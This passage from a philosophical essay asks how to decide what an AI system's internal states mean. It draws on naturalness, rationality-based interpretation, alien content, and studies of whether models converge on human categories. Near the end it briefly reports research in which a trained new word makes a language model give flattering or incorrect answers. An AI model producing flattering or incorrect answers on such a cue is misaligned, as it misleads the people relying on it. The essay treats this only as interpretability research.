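Every score in the Paris example depended on a canonical language, and changing that language can reverse the ranking, as it did with green and grue. Karl's interpreter could ignore this because the two belong to the same species and find much the same things reasonable. A neural network may have less in common with its interpreters. They could base their ranking of contents on the structure of the world, a human language, what a reasonable thinker would generalise, or the network's own inner states.

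### Natural and "shmatural"

Lewis and Sider held that how natural a property is depends on the world and not on who is thinking about it. If they are right, we don't have to choose whose standard to apply to an AI system. Green is more natural than grue whether a person, a Martian or a network is thinking about emeralds.

Shamik Dasgupta asks why anyone should care about this ranking. As Sider (2022) explains in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, one can construct a "shmatural" counterpart for every natural property, in the way Goodman constructed grue from green. "Shmeference" is then the relation that favours shmatural properties, just as reference, on Lewis's view, favours natural ones. Lewis can say that reference by its nature favours natural properties, but shmeference equally favours shmatural ones by its nature. Crazy Cate, who wrote definitions in permuted terms, could say that she studies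 shmeference and ask what is so special about reference.

Believers in naturalness need an answer because they think it is an objective fact that people ought to expect green emeralds and that scientists ought to look for laws stated in natural terms. Dasgupta accepts these obligations but is willing to explain them by facts about people. Goodman, for instance, thought we should project "green" because it is the word we have always used to make predictions. On that explanation, an AI system that had always sorted stones into grue and bleen would have just as good a reason to keep doing so.

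One might reply that this is simply what "ought" means. P. F. Strawson similarly held that learning from experience is reasonable because that is part of what we mean by "reasonable". But imagine people who, with every black raven they see, become more confident that the next one won't be black. They could say that this is what *they* mean by "reasonable", and then each side's choice seems arbitrary.

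Sider thinks we can do better once we understand what makes a claim objective. English usage may settle that an appletini, a sour apple drink in a V-shaped glass, is a martini. But whether it is one doesn't seem like an objective question, because speakers could easily have used "martini" more strictly, and the stricter meaning would have served the same purpose and been no less natural. Suppose, by contrast, that there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant all lithium except that atom, but this meaning is much less natural than the real one, so the claim is still objective.

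On Sider's account, a claim fails to be objective only if a rival meaning would change its truth value, do the same job and be just as natural. The rival meaning of "ought", on which scientists ought to look for laws in shmatural terms, is far less natural than ours. (This assumes that a correct account of "ought" would mention natural properties. Sider sketches such an account but doesn't claim to have a complete one.)

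Dasgupta could then define "shmobjectivity", with shmaturalness in place of naturalness, and point out that the obligation to look for laws is not shmobjective. Sider agrees that it isn't, but sees no reason to care. He wants to give believers in naturalness a reasonable way to resist the challenge, and doesn't expect to convince Dasgupta or anyone who is undecided.

That is a fair defence for someone who already holds the view, but it gives other researchers no reason to rank a model's contents by naturalness. The world's ranking is also hard to use in practice. Nobody can write out the definition of a shoe in terms of physics, so researchers would have to estimate the ranking from human judgments about which things are alike.

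### English as the canonical language

Perhaps we should openly use a human vocabulary. Williams points out that the method of adding up definitions works with any canonical language, and that each language gives a different account of reference. He calls the result parochial eligibility when the language is one that people happen to speak. He tests the idea on English, where shoes, string and sealing wax need no definitions because the language already has words for them.

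The choice of language looks arbitrary, since nobody can say why it should be English rather than French or Mandarin, or English as it is rather than as it might have been. This is awkward for a language model trained on several languages, because if the interpreter's language settles ties, a Chinese engineer and a British one might attribute different beliefs to the same model and both be correct.

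Suppose French speakers use "vert" much as English speakers use "green", but apply it to colours slightly closer to blue. "Vert" should then mean a slightly bluer range of colours. English has a short word for green but none for the bluer range, so parochial eligibility favours interpreting "vert" as green. This does no harm if eligibility only breaks exact ties, because the bluer range fits French usage better. But if eligibility can outweigh a small difference in fit, it can lead us to misinterpret "vert" as green.

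This objection applies equally to AI models. Suppose a model that moderates comments has a category slightly wider than what people call "harassment". If we favoured contents with English names, we would interpret the category as meaning harassment and count the extra comments as mistakes, like the 300 "Lyon" answers.

The objection from demonstratives applies to the canonical language whatever system is being interpreted. An interpreter could use the English word "that" to pick out a permuted counterpart of green, and do the same for every other content in the permuted interpretation. Each content would then have the shortest possible definition. Researchers do something similar when they add a label like "feature 4,117" for part of a network to their vocabulary, because the label is short however strange the feature is. The remedy for both people and models is to ban demonstratives and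 invented labels from the canonical language, but one then needs a principle for deciding which words may stay.

Williams also imagines the Ectoplasmians, who live in a place whose most important characteristics we have no words for. They could surely refer to the things around them, but a ranking based on English gives us no reason to expect that we would correctly identify what they refer to. Whether this applies to an AI system, and how far, depends on what it learned from. A language model learned from human writing, so people already have words for most of what it has read about. A system that finds patterns in raw sensor readings is much more like an Ectoplasmian.

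Using English as the canonical language also gives up some of what made Lewis's proposal attractive. His measure led to a prediction that Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass. If the canonical language contains the ordinary word "mass", we learn only that Newton was talking about mass, not whether he was talking about rest mass. And since English contains "refers" and "true", Lewis could no longer explain reference without presupposing it. This circularity matters to someone who wants to know what makes a guess about a model's beliefs correct, though an engineer who only wants a good guess can ignore it.

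Williams thinks choosing a better language than plain English could fix some of these problems, but any choice leaves us with something like an arbitrary list of favoured properties. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether reference explains anything. Hartry Field compared reference with chemical valence, which measures how atoms combine. Nobody would accept a list of elements and their valence numbers as an account of valence, because valence explains what happens in reactions and a list does not. If only the truth conditions of whole sentences explain what speakers do, a list might be a good enough account of what single words refer to.

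This would make English a reasonable choice for deciding between Paris and Lyon in the permuted interpretation, which leaves all truth conditions unchanged. But the world reading and the text reading have different truth conditions, so the choice between them shouldn't depend on an arbitrary list.

### What would make the thinker reasonable?

Williams later stopped treating naturalness as a separate constraint. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2020) explains representation in three layers, starting with perception and intention. Williams's précis of the book (2021) illustrates the bottom layer with a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room warms. The strip's shape represents a temperature because the strip has the function of being bent by that temperature. Human perceptions represent things in roughly the same way.

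Beliefs need a different treatment, since a person whose mind is working well can have false ones. Sally has good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls down. Williams proposes that the correct interpretation of Sally's beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. Language, the top layer, gets its content from thought through conventions.

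Being rational has to mean more than being consistent and choosing suitable means to one's ends. Sally perceives and acts on only a limited region around her, so an interpreter could leave her beliefs about things inside this bubble alone and scramble her beliefs about everything outside it. Chalmers describes this problem, which Williams calls the bubble puzzle, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*. Williams excludes such interpretations by requiring substantive rationality, which means responding well to reasons, and Sally has no reason to think that the world changes completely just out of sight.

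The preference for natural contents then follows from the preference for rational thinkers. Williams (2021) argues in *Reply to Critics* that bizarre properties like grue are "impotent", meaning unfit to appear in genuine explanations. Sally forms general beliefs to explain what she observes. If her concepts stood for impotent properties, she would be accepting bad explanations, so that interpretation makes her less rational than the ordinary one does. Williams also applies a version of the argument to induction, much like Weatherson's point about "green" and the emeralds. *Normative Reference Magnets* uses the theory, together with assumptions about right and wrong, to explain why people with very different moral opinions can still mean the same thing by "wrong".

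A version of Dasgupta's challenge applies here. One could define "shmationality", which favours grue-like explanations, and ask why the correct interpretation should make Sally rational rather than shmational. Williams treats facts about justification as basic in this theory.

Williams says in the précis that our theories of justification are "designed for the human case" and often presuppose facts about how human minds work. To apply his theory to an alien mind, we would need an account of alien rationality, or an account of rationality abstract enough to cover every kind of thinker, and we have neither.

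Some apparent differences in rationality are only differences in evidence. Suppose a network learns from sequences in which no symbol ever appears more than five times in a row. After five a's, it predicts a different symbol. Someone who hasn't seen the training data might think the network reasons backwards, like the people with the ravens, but the data support its prediction. Lewis made the same allowance for Karl and his false maps. But the training data support rules like "no more than five in a row until 2050, and no more than six after that" just as well as they support "no more than five in a row". To call it unreasonable to learn a rule with a 2050 cutoff, we need a standard that doesn't come from the data.

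A case from the philosopher Imogen Dickie raises another difficulty. Sally watches balls fly past and notices that the red ones always turn upwards. They turn because a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet on a whim, so colour explains nothing, and a twisted interpretation of "red" would seem to make Sally no less rational. Williams replies that Sally is still justified, because she is reasoning well from biased data. He adapts Alvin Plantinga's view that a justified belief comes from a properly working system that aims at true beliefs and reliably produces them in normal circumstances, unlike those in the demon's world.

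For a language model, this reply depends on what the model aims at, which is unsettled. Its training rewarded it for predicting text, and perhaps later for pleasing the people who rated its answers. If we say that it nevertheless aims at true beliefs about France, we have assumed something close to the world reading. If we say that it aims at predicting what people write, we have nearly accepted the text reading.

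Chalmers doubts that substantive rationality helps determine content at all. We can easily imagine people with no morals and, with slightly more difficulty, people who never learn from experience, and we could work out what such people believe. We would find it much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions or systematically acts against their own goals. Chalmers concludes that logic and choosing means that suit one's goals matter far more to interpretation than induction or morality do.

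This is a good reason for caution with AI systems, which may generalise in ways that strike people as unreasonable. An interpreter shouldn't rule that out in advance. Williams can answer that, on his theory, the correct interpretation is the most rational one overall, which may still include some bad reasoning. Chalmers also offers an alternative in which concepts inherit content from perception. Sally's concept of distance would get its content from seeing distances. If a text-only model has anything like perception, it perceives text, so this alternative may favour the text reading.

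### Removing the human parts from a theory

Williams would need an account of rationality that doesn't presuppose a human mind. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) try to develop theories of meaning that don't presuppose one either. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her finances.

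Cappelen and Dever favour externalist theories of meaning, on which content depends partly on a system's history and surroundings. They therefore don't expect to find content in the network's weights, any more than one could find a banknote's value in its molecules. But philosophers built these theories for humans. For example, Jones's visual experience may represent a snake partly because he belongs to a species that evolved among dangerous snakes. SmartCredit has no evolutionary history, so Cappelen and Dever recommend "anthropocentric abstraction", which means removing the human details from a theory while keeping the pattern. One might keep the idea of a history that fitted the system for a task, but replace evolution with training.

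It is hard to know when to stop, because a theory is empty if all that remains of it is that content depends on some relation to the environment. Cappelen and Dever decide by asking what purpose attributions of content serve, and they adapt an idea from Timothy Williamson. Suppose Alex wrongly thinks he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at Bea and says that she is brave, generous and musical. She is none of these things, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, is all three. If we wanted to make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, we would say that "she" refers to Ceres. Williamson instead maximises what Alex *knows*. Alex can see that Bea is in front of him, so "she" refers to Bea.

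Cappelen and Dever change whose knowledge counts by choosing the theory of meaning that gives the *interpreter* the most knowledge, since people build AI systems to learn from them. This makes human interests part of the standard, and they accept that other interpreters, including AI systems, might have other interests. The standard works well as a policy for using SmartCredit, but is harder to accept as an account of what gives the score its meaning, since a bank and a regulator may want to learn different things from the same score.

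### Contents without human words

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that no such general theory covers both people and AI systems. They argue that an AI system could have alien content, which human language does not or cannot express. It could also have an alien metasemantics, meaning that its states might get their content in a different way from human words and thoughts.

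Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which people could simply name, or it might cut across categories like disease and violence, so that people wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for.

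In this example, the AI system at least sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, as a human predicate does. A system that draws maps might be harder to understand. If it can keep improving its own methods, it may adopt increasingly strange projections and mix spatial, temporal and political relations, until nobody recognises the results as maps. Even fluent English can have unfamiliar content. The outputs of GPT-3, an early large language model, might express complicated constraints on probabilities rather than claims that are true or false.

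In 2021, Cappelen and Dever warned against concluding that AI systems *must* have wildly alien contents because their computations are hard to follow. Human brains are also hard to follow, so a complicated mechanism is not evidence of alien content. Their warning is compatible with the later paper, because a system may still have alien content for other reasons.

Alien content need not be gerrymandered. The factor behind the early deaths might be a real unity in nature that people have overlooked. A ranking based on the world's structure could then place it high, while a ranking based on English would place it below any rival with a short English description. This is the clearest advantage of Lewis's standard over a parochial one.

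Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with contents we lack. One is bridging, which means finding contents of our own that correspond to the alien ones without being the same. They compare this with how people might interpret "ouch". If "ouch" only expresses pain and doesn't state anything, no statement translates it exactly, but a listener who takes it as "I am in pain" will understand the speaker well enough for most purposes. Bridging might also help us give instructions to AI systems. If a system has no concept of injury, we can't literally tell it not to injure people, but it may have a concept that depends on facts about human flourishing, and we could use that concept instead.

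Integration means acquiring the alien content ourselves. We might introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever the AI system detects when its red light flashes. If "gloobish" just means "has the feature that makes the light flash", we have learned almost nothing, just as someone who knows no Greek learns nothing by inventing a word that means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means. We want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with the AI system only connecting our word to it. People do this when they defer to experts about the meaning of a technical term. It isn't clear that anyone can defer in this way to a system that may not know anything, or that deferring would give our word the system's content.

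Neither method breaks ties. If it is indeterminate whether the AI system detects one feature or a grue-like variant, then it is also indeterminate what "gloobish" means. Building a bridge likewise depends on a view of what the system represents, so two interpreters who disagree about that will build bridges to different concepts.

### The pet rock

If an AI system's states can get their content in an alien way, it is hard to see what stops us from finding content everywhere. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and has no causal link to anyone's use of words. Alex answers that those are human ways of meaning something, and that rocks do it by having quartz crystals in certain places.

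Cappelen and Dever reply that a proposed source of content must be able to produce the kind of thing that content is. In their analogy, creatures without money or banks could have a recession, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity and barter can slow down. But their recession could not consist in everyone needing a haircut. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever gives a system content must be able to explain why one state is true in some situations and another state in others, and the position of the quartz crystals does not explain this.

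This answer assumes that we know what content is. If the content is so alien that it doesn't have truth conditions, Cappelen and Dever turn to what content is for. They imagine an AI system that guides the world economy, and whose contents are supposed to be probability distributions over strategies in certain games. These can plausibly be called contents because they help us assess how well the system does its job, just as attributing beliefs to people helps us assess how well they act. If a system has no job that resembles anything people use content for, we can ask what purpose those uses serve, then what that purpose serves, and so on. Cappelen and Dever see no limit to how many times we might have to repeat the question.

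Their reply deals with the rock, but it still relies on a human standard at each level, because people have to judge whether the system uses a state in a way similar enough to how they use their own beliefs. The reply also provides a test for whether something has content at all, but no way to choose between contents. Green and grue both provide truth conditions, and we could usually assess the system equally well with either.

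### Measuring in the system's own terms

The remaining option is to let each system supply its own canonical language, as Williams does for public languages. According to Pautz's review of *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Williams measures the simplicity of a theory of what a speaker's words mean by the theory's length in the basic terms of her own language of thought. If French speakers think in terms of a slightly bluer colour, "vert" means that colour. Ectoplasmians can have words for whatever they think about, and Goodman's speaker can mean grue by "grue".

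Pautz asks what happens if someone speaks a public language but has no inner one. Large language models could be real examples, since they produce English sentences but may have no inner states that work like words. Pautz (2021) also imagines an early human and a twin with the same experiences and dispositions, except that the twin's brain is a network with no separate state for each belief. Williams's original theory implies that the twin has no beliefs. But if someone switched between the two kinds of brain every hour without noticing, it would be absurd to say that their beliefs kept vanishing.

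Williams accepted the criticism. On his revised theory, each kind of creature has its own range of possible interpretations, "tailored" to how it is built, and the correct one is the most rational in that range. An interpretation assigns contents to a creature's inner words if it thinks in sentences, or to its inner maps if it thinks in maps. He has octopuses and future general AI in mind, among others. The revision removes the assumption that every thinker has an inner language, but a thinker without one has no inner definitions whose length we could measure.

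Suppose a model does have one, with three basic inner signs, G, B and E, and a compound state C, built as "(G and E) or (B and not E)". Two interpretations fit everything else about the model equally well. "Early" again means first examined before 2050.

| Inner state | Connectives in the model's own terms | Standard interpretation | Deviant interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | green | grue |
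| B | 0 | blue | bleen |
| E | 0 | early | early |
| C | 4 | grue | green |

The deviant interpretation is coherent, because green can be defined from grue and bleen in this way. Both interpretations have a total of 4, so we cannot use the measure to choose between them. By this measure, whatever G stands for is simple *for this model*. We would already have to know that G stands for green to conclude that green is the simple content.

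Williams avoids this circle by applying the measure only to public words, after rationality has already settled what Sally's inner terms mean. A ranking relative to each system can therefore help settle what a model's words mean once we know what its inner states mean, but it can't settle what the inner states mean.

For the inner states, interpreters can still disagree about what the model's basic terms are and what those terms stand for. One interpreter may count single neurons as the basic terms, and another the features found by a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can make progress on this first question by studying how the network computes. But to argue that the basic term G stands for green, interpreters will have to appeal to the world's structure, to their own language or to what it would be reasonable for the model to think.

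## Do AI systems divide the world as people do?

If an AI system sorted things much as people do, it would matter less whose standard of naturalness an interpreter used, because a ranking based on English and a ranking based on the system's own terms would mostly agree. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence about how neural networks sort things, but it bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that models resemble one another, that they resemble people, and that what they have in common is natural. The first two could be true without the third, just as schoolchildren who learn from the same bad textbook can agree with one another, and perhaps with their teacher, and still be wrong.

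### Which pictures are alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who know the world outside their cave only by its shadows on the wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two sets of shadows cast by the same world.

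A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and two inputs count as similar if their lists are similar. The numbers in one network's lists don't correspond to those in another's, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs were neighbours in each network. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. Suppose one picture shows a harbour. They would find the ten pictures nearest to it in the vision model, and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. If two of those captions belong to two of those pictures, the score for the harbour is 0.2. The overall score is the average for all the pairs. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, and two models with the same neighbours throughout would score 1.

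Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. But agreement between language and vision models only reached 0.16, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Certain networks that learn which observations occur close together end up with

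similarity of a and b = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. Suppose ships and harbours each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, and appear together in 5 per cent. They occur together five times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Since pictures and captions match one to one, these frequencies are the same for both, and so both networks arrive at 1.6.

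The proof shows that networks will agree if their data have the same statistics, but not that they will agree on natural properties. Green and grue, for example, have the same frequencies in all the data so far, so a similarity score computed from those frequencies will be the same for both.

Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together, in images or in text, and both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive differences between colours. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that what vision and language models share reflects fine distinctions that people make.

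### A car in the same pose

The similarity score between two networks depends heavily on how it is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many measures of similarity go up when networks get larger, even if the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more chance correlations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two networks with 30 layers each give 900 chances for a high score by luck.

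To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured the scores again. After they adjusted for these chance scores, most of the convergence in measures of overall shape disappeared. There was still agreement about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also found a problem with comparing models by their nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, a picture of a car may have few other cars near it, so its neighbours are the same in both models. Among millions, its nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it can be a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew to 15 million captioned pictures, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.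 Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models stayed steady when the researchers counted the nearest one per cent of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items.

The two kinds of model sort things into the same broad categories, such as cars, but arrange the things within them differently. Neither arrangement is gerrymandered, because sharing a pose and sharing a make are both real similarities between cars. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that similarity between models will reveal a single ranking by naturalness, because one arrangement can't put every real similarity first.

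Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend for language models to agree more with vision models as they improve on reasoning and knowledge tests did not continue in newer models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test. The agreement itself rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues again looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so their result supports convergence on broad categories but does not address the disagreement within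 them.

Good performance doesn't guarantee agreement even between two copies of one design. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes small image classifiers that performed about equally well but arranged their categories differently. One put trucks between cars and ships, and another put them between cars and horses. (These networks had only two dimensions in which to arrange everything; in other experiments, wider networks were more alike.)

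None of these measures can break the tie between the standard and permuted interpretations of "Paris". They compare the positions of inputs in a network, and those positions are the same whether we interpret a state as being about Paris or Lyon. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism. Suppose horses set off a certain state, and cows on dark nights occasionally do too. Measures of correlation can't determine whether the state represents horses and is sometimes mistaken, or represents horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights and is always right. Finding a similar state in another network doesn't help, because the same question arises there.

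### A shared world or shared labels?

Models might agree because they have all learned the structure of the world, or because people gave them similar data and tasks. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation on small networks in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. In one experiment, pairs of networks learned from the same pictures, each combining a shape, a digit and a colour. In some pairs, one network had to name the shape and the other the digit. In others, both had to name all three features. The more the required labels had in common, the more similar the networks became. In other experiments, networks usually became more similar as their training data overlapped more, and overlap in both data and tasks had the strongest effect.

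This shows that people's choices can produce agreement, but not how much of the agreement between large models comes from those choices. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that the training data of today's large models can't be completely independent, and calls it an open question how to separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared world. Comparing vision models with language models helps only a little, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about.

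An experiment in Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) has the same difficulty. For each word, they computed the change in a model's activations that would most increase its tendency to produce that word, using a technique that other researchers had developed on Claude models. They then fitted a rotation to map these changes from one model to another, using some words to fit it and others to test it. In one test, they took the change from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's activations as it processed a photograph of a dog. The vision-language model answered "elephant".

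That model had learned from pictures paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow also tried image classifiers that had never seen any text. A rotated change from a language model raised the odds of the intended category, relative to the others, by a factor of about twenty. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was 23 per cent as large as that of the classifier's own version of the change. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, which is roughly what the work of Koepke and colleagues would suggest.

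These classifiers had not been trained on text, but people had chosen their 1,000 categories and labelled their training pictures. Vision models trained without such labels did not match the language models in this way, although their activations showed some similarity. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the match requires training a model to produce meaningful outputs, such as category labels. But because the match appeared where people had supplied the categories, it is better evidence that models learn human categories from people than that any learner would find those categories on its own.

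Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, give conditions under which two networks must agree up to a rotation. The two kinds of data must come from the same world, and the examples that training treats as belonging together must relate the same states of that world. But someone has to decide which examples belong together, and if people decide this the same way for both networks, their choices partly explain the agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what the networks would be converging to.

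How much the cause of agreement matters depends on which ranking one wants to defend. Someone who uses English as the canonical language for a model trained on English text can welcome agreement whatever its cause, because they only want to guess the model's categories. But someone who wants a ranking based on the structure of the world, as Lewis did, can't count a hundred models trained on the same internet as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

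### When can one model's concepts be translated into another's?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take a more theoretical approach, and ask when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to be translatable into another's. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain what it observes without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

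- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

In a gas that has settled, temperature roughly meets both conditions. It can be measured in any part of the container, and once it is known, examining the molecules in one part gives almost no further information about those in a distant part.

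According to the theorem, if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variable meets the mediation condition, then Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's. This is because Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂ in his model, so it must contain any information that both of them reveal. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once it is known, and Alice's variable would then have to be determined by X₁ alone. Bob could equally well use X₂, so Alice's variable would also have to be determined by X₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

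Real cases meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. Suppose Carol has a coin that may be biased to any degree, with all degrees equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates between the two batches, because once it is known, the first batch gives no further information about the second. The more common side is nearly redundant, since both batches will show the same one unless the coin is almost fair. After Carol sees one batch, her average uncertainty about which side was more common in the other is 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the more common side. So if Alice talks about which side usually comes up and Bob thinks only in terms of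 bias, Bob can translate what she says.

The more common side isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out too much. If Carol knows only that heads came up more often, learning that the first batch had 900 heads rather than 510 still helps her predict the second. The bias leaves out less, and each batch alone is enough to estimate it well.

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* applies the idea to the meanings of words. The same two researchers ran a program twice, from different starting points, to sort iris flowers into groups by their measurements. Knowing a flower's group in one run left about 0.22 of the 1.57 bits of uncertainty about its group in the other. If words stand for groups like these, a child who has already formed the groups needs only about one example to learn each word.

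This measure seems to provide some of what Lewis wanted from naturalness, since it depends on how the parts of the world are related and is defined without reference to physics or English. But it has two limits. First, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply to someone whose predictions differ from ours, such as a person who expects emeralds first examined after 2049 to be blue. Second, it treats two variables as equivalent if each determines the other. If Bob used a scrambled scale on which a bias of 0.2 has the label 0.9 and vice versa, his variable would meet both conditions exactly as well as Alice's, so the conditions can't determine which scale is more natural.

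The result also depends on how one divides the observations into parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that different agents agree on which things are near each other in space and time, and can therefore divide the world in the same way. This is reasonable for people, and probably for robots. But a language model receives a sequence of words, and positions in a text are not locations in the physical world. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two encyclopedias. From either, one can work out that Paris is the capital of France, and also that people write that it is. If these two facts always go together in the data, each determines the other, and the theorem can't be used to choose between an interpretation about the world and one about text.

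### Patterns that people do not see

Someone can change a picture of a panda so slightly that nobody notices, and an image classifier will confidently label it a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the classifier is often responding to a real pattern in the data, rather than malfunctioning as many researchers had thought.

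Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to a picture. Let y be +1 for pictures in a category and −1 for the others. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that the feature correlates with the category. It is robust if it stays useful even when an adversary makes the worst small change to each picture. Training a classifier for accuracy alone rewards it for using any useful feature, robust or not. They write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

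To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they would change a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an existing classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat". They did this for the whole set and trained a new classifier on the result. Anyone learning from what they could see in these pictures would learn nothing useful about cats, but the new classifier did well on ordinary photographs. It must have learned from patterns that people can't see in the altered pictures, and those patterns must also be present in real photographs of cats. In another experiment, they removed most such patterns from the training pictures, and ordinary training then produced a classifier that was much harder to fool.

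In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) compares these features to grue. W. V. O. Quine had suggested that people find green things alike because noticing green helped their ancestors survive. That is some reason to trust our sense of similarity, but it doesn't show that properties we fail to notice are useless for prediction. Perhaps a network starts with a different and sometimes better standard of similarity.

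The comparison with grue is helpful only up to a point, because the hidden features have already predicted the right labels for new pictures. Nobody has evidence that grue predicts better than green, since both have fitted every observation so far. The hidden features should therefore be taken more seriously than grue, but predictive success doesn't make them natural. Buckner points out that they might be artefacts, like the flare that a camera lens produces in bright light. Lens flare is a good sign that the sun was in front of the camera, but it isn't part of the landscape. Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can say which hidden features belong to the world.

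The features may also be less alien than they seem. In experiments that Buckner describes, people shown nonsense images could often guess which labels a computer would give the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some hidden features appear meaningless only in isolation, because they are fragments of patterns that people recognise, while others are accidents of a particular data set.

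Suppose an interpreter preferred "cat" to "cat or picture with a certain faint texture" because "cat" is more natural, and treated the classifier's answers on the altered pictures as errors. This would be the same mistake as dismissing the 300 "Lyon" answers, and the interpreter would miss the pattern that explains how the classifier works.

### Learning a machine's concepts

Image classifiers and language models learn from human data. The chess program AlphaZero is a better test of whether a system will find human concepts on its own, because it learned only by playing against itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its activations contained many concepts that human players use. But AlphaZero and human players follow the same rules, and those rules define a far smaller world than the one people talk about.

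AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that human players lacked. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for directions that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's answers, and all four did better on new positions afterwards. This is modest evidence because there were so few players, and it doesn't show that each grandmaster acquired exactly the concept AlphaZero had. But it suggests that a useful category can be missing from human chess vocabulary and that people can learn it from enough examples. Since such categories help to win games, they may be quite natural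 by the standards of chess.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, John Hewitt and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of a certain kind of answer, such as flattering or incorrect ones. Putting the word in a prompt then made the model give answers of that kind. This resembles coining "gloobish" for whatever makes an AI system's red light flash, except that here people chose the examples and the model learned the word.

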